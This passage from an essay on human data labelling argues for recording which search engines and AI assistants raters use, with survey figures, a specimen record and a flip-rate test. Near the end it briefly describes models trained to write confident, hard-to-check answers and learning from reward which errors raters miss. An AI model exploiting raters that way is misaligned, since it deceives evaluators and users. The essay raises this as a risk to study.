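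Estimates of AI use now depend heavily on which platform the raters come from. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent way to confirm who had used AI, so these figures depend on signs such as pasted text.

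Trying to prevent AI use can lower the quality of answers, as it did when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, they detected no AI use in a group they had only asked to avoid it, but this could be chance because so few people there used AI even without being asked not to.

All these figures come from tasks in which people write. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text to inspect. Clicking takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot, but a chatbot can also make the choice in seconds. So the rate of undeclared AI use in preference labels could be well above or below the rate for written answers.

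Undeclared AI use would be especially harmful when developers use human labels to check an AI judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, but a fifth of the "human" labels come from the same model and always match it. Measured agreement would rise to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%, or 76%, because the judge would partly be compared with its own output.

Researchers disagree about what to do with answers they suspect are AI-generated. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Just over half of the 44 excluded such answers, about a quarter kept them but flagged them, and six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey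 itself.

### Existing forms and laws

Existing documentation templates cover parts of the problem. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for experiments in which people assess computer-generated text, includes a question about whether evaluators had a time limit for each judgment. CrowdWorkSheets, a list of questions for people who create crowdsourced datasets, covers instructions, platforms and pay. A 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues is for human baselines, which are people's scores on tests that AI models also take. Effort matters for these baselines because comparing models with people who rushed would be unfair. None of the three is designed to record how each rater used a search engine or an AI assistant on each item.

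Researchers can complete a checklist carefully and still not report raters' tools. Han and colleagues followed the Responsible NLP checklist, which computational linguists complete when submitting papers, and documented consent, recruitment and demographics, but their account of the annotation includes no rule about raters' use of search or AI.

Laws are even less specific. The EU's AI Act includes labelling procedures in the technical documentation it requires for high-risk systems. California's law on training data transparency requires developers of generative AI to publish the types of labels in their datasets. Neither mentions raters' search engines, AI assistants or time. The documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, because it covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. But developers don't have to publish their answers, which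 could be as vague as "trained contractors".

### A specimen record

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels on factual answers and gives raters an assistant that finds quotations. A useful record could fit on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Is every factual claim in this answer correct?" (yes or no), with the full instructions attached |
| Tools allowed | Google Search, a calculator and the supplied assistant |
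| Tools required | None |
| Tools banned | Other chatbots and AI summaries on results pages |
| Tools used | Search for 41% of labels, the assistant for 63%, neither for 22%; 3% of raters reported using another chatbot |
| Sources and dates | Open web, 2–20 March 2026; websites and access dates stored with each label |
| Assistant | QuoteFinder 2.1, unchanged throughout; showed up to three quotations with links, but no explanation or verdict |
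| Time | 10 minutes allowed; median of 2 minutes 40 seconds spent, excluding breaks |
| Pay | $18 an hour, with no quota or bonus |
| Combining labels | Majority of three; individual labels also released |
| Gold labels | 500 items; two specialists with open web access, no assistant and no time limit; a third settled disagreements |
| What the reward model saw | The prompt and the answer, but no quotations or web pages |

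Reports should also give the "tools used" entry for each label, not just as an average, so that readers can analyse the labels that came from searches separately. Pooled labels may not accurately describe either the raters who searched or those who didn't.

Dates matter because a correct label can later become wrong. Nvidia's guidelines use the example of how many times Spain has won the European football championship. "Three times" was right until July 2024, when Spain won a fourth. The guidelines required raters to mark answers as outdated if they missed events up to the end of that month. Without the date, a later user might think these raters had miscounted.

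The developer needs to record both the assistant's name and what it displayed, because quotations and verdicts affect raters differently. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find documents for expert questions, describes this display well. Annotators first saw the question, the supposedly correct answer and an AI-written explanation, with a warning that the explanation might be wrong. They then judged from their own knowledge whether the answer was correct. Readers who know the research on AI explanations will see from this description that they should check for over-reliance on the AI.

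Reports should also include the question raters answered, because it determines which tools are relevant. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), more than 3,600 people in five countries chose between AI responses based on their own opinions instead of a set of criteria. A missing search log is a smaller problem for that dataset than for one about factual accuracy.

The last two entries can help explain why careful raters disagree with the gold labels, or why a reward model fails to learn from accurate labels.

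### Testing whether the tools matter

A record of the raters' tools doesn't show how much those tools affected the labels. To measure the effect, the developer has to relabel some items with different tools and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of labels that change.

Liu and colleagues did part of this by having people without AI tools relabel items from the gold set, which raters had originally labelled with those tools available. The new labels differed from the old ones on 19% of objective items and 24% of subjective ones. Some labels would have changed even with the same tools, but nobody relabelled the items that way to measure how many. Ordinary disagreement probably caused many of the changes, because they were more common on subjective items, where tools for checking facts should matter least. In RideWay, two people with the same instructions and information disagreed on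 5 of 23 pairs (22%), although pairs of this kind are especially hard to judge.

A better test includes a control group. The developer picks 400 items at random and splits them in half. Raters relabel one half with the original toolset and the other with a second toolset, for example one where search is required instead of optional. The question, pay, type of rater and delay since the first label are the same for both halves.

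| | Items relabelled | Labels changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second toolset | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Original toolset | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The difference is 8 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The tools therefore account for about 8 points, with a margin of error of 7. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15, so the test shows that the toolset matters but not whether the effect is small or large. To narrow the margin to 3 points, the developer would need about 1,000 items in each group. Splitting the original 200 items per group into four topics would widen the margin to about 14 points per topic, which is too wide to be much use.

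The direction of the changes is more informative than the total. If 30 of the 36 changed labels went from "correct" to "incorrect", while the control group's changes split evenly, the second toolset probably exposed errors that raters had been missing. If both groups' changes split evenly, raters accept about the same number of answers with either toolset, though not necessarily the same ones.

This simple test can also miss a large effect. Suppose raters without search are guessing, so they change half their labels when asked again, while raters with search always find the right answer. A guess is wrong half the time, so the flip rate is 50% in both groups and the test shows no effect, even though search made every label correct.

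The developer can fix this by also measuring consistency under the second toolset, with raters labeling a third group of items twice. The developer then subtracts the average of the two same-toolset flip rates from the flip rate between toolsets. In the guessing example, this gives 50 − (50 + 0) / 2, or 25 points. If raters in the earlier example changed only 4% of labels when they repeated the task with the second toolset, the estimate would rise from 8 points to 18 − (10 + 4) / 2, or 11. For yes-or-no labels made independently, the corrected figure is the average squared change in an item's probability of getting a "yes".

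Even the corrected figure doesn't show which toolset gives more accurate labels, since a bad search engine could change as many labels as a good one. To find out whether the new labels are more accurate, the developer has to compare them with gold labels. The developer also has to disclose how people made the gold labels.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

Relabelling 400 items would cost between $40 and $280 at the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that Liu and colleagues report. It would cost about $6,700 to $10,000 if specialists spent ten minutes on each item at JudgmentBench's rates of $100 to $150 an hour. A developer who can't afford this for every dataset could run the test once for each type of task and repeat it when the tools change.

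Logging raters' tool use reliably takes effort. Zhu and colleagues built a browser extension that recorded searches, results pages, clicks and times. Annotators sometimes searched before switching it on or forgot to switch it off, so other people had to check the logs. The extension could record that an AI summary appeared on a page, but not whether the annotator read it. An easier method is to ask raters after each item whether they searched or used AI, though they may forget or lie.

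Raters have good reason to lie about their tools if an honest answer costs them money. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-generated answers, 17 rejected workers' submissions and 7 withheld payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use. A developer who wants accurate reports should do the same and tell raters so in advance.

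Detailed logs also intrude on raters' privacy. Search histories can reveal health problems or political interests, and keystroke logs can capture a password typed in the wrong window. Xu and Malkin told participants that the study would record what they typed and where they clicked. Zhu and colleagues limited their extension to task sessions and collected no cookies or other browsing history. For most datasets, the developer could publish whether a rater searched, which websites they used and roughly how long they took, without releasing the raw logs. Removing names may not protect raters' identities in a small team. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, whose coworkers might recognise them from their working hours.

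Another objection is that disclosure helps people game the ratings. If a company knows that raters on a leaderboard spend 40 seconds per answer and rarely search, it can train its model to write confident answers that are hard to check. This is a risk for public leaderboards, where the competitors don't run the rating process. The objection is weaker for a developer's own training data, because a model can learn from the reward which errors raters miss, even without disclosure, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests.

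Disclosure can provide most of its benefit without revealing the details that would help someone cheat. A leaderboard can publish its instructions to raters, how long they typically take and how often they search, while keeping its test questions and methods of detecting AI use secret. Competitors would still learn that raters seldom check facts, but everyone who relies on the rankings would learn it too.
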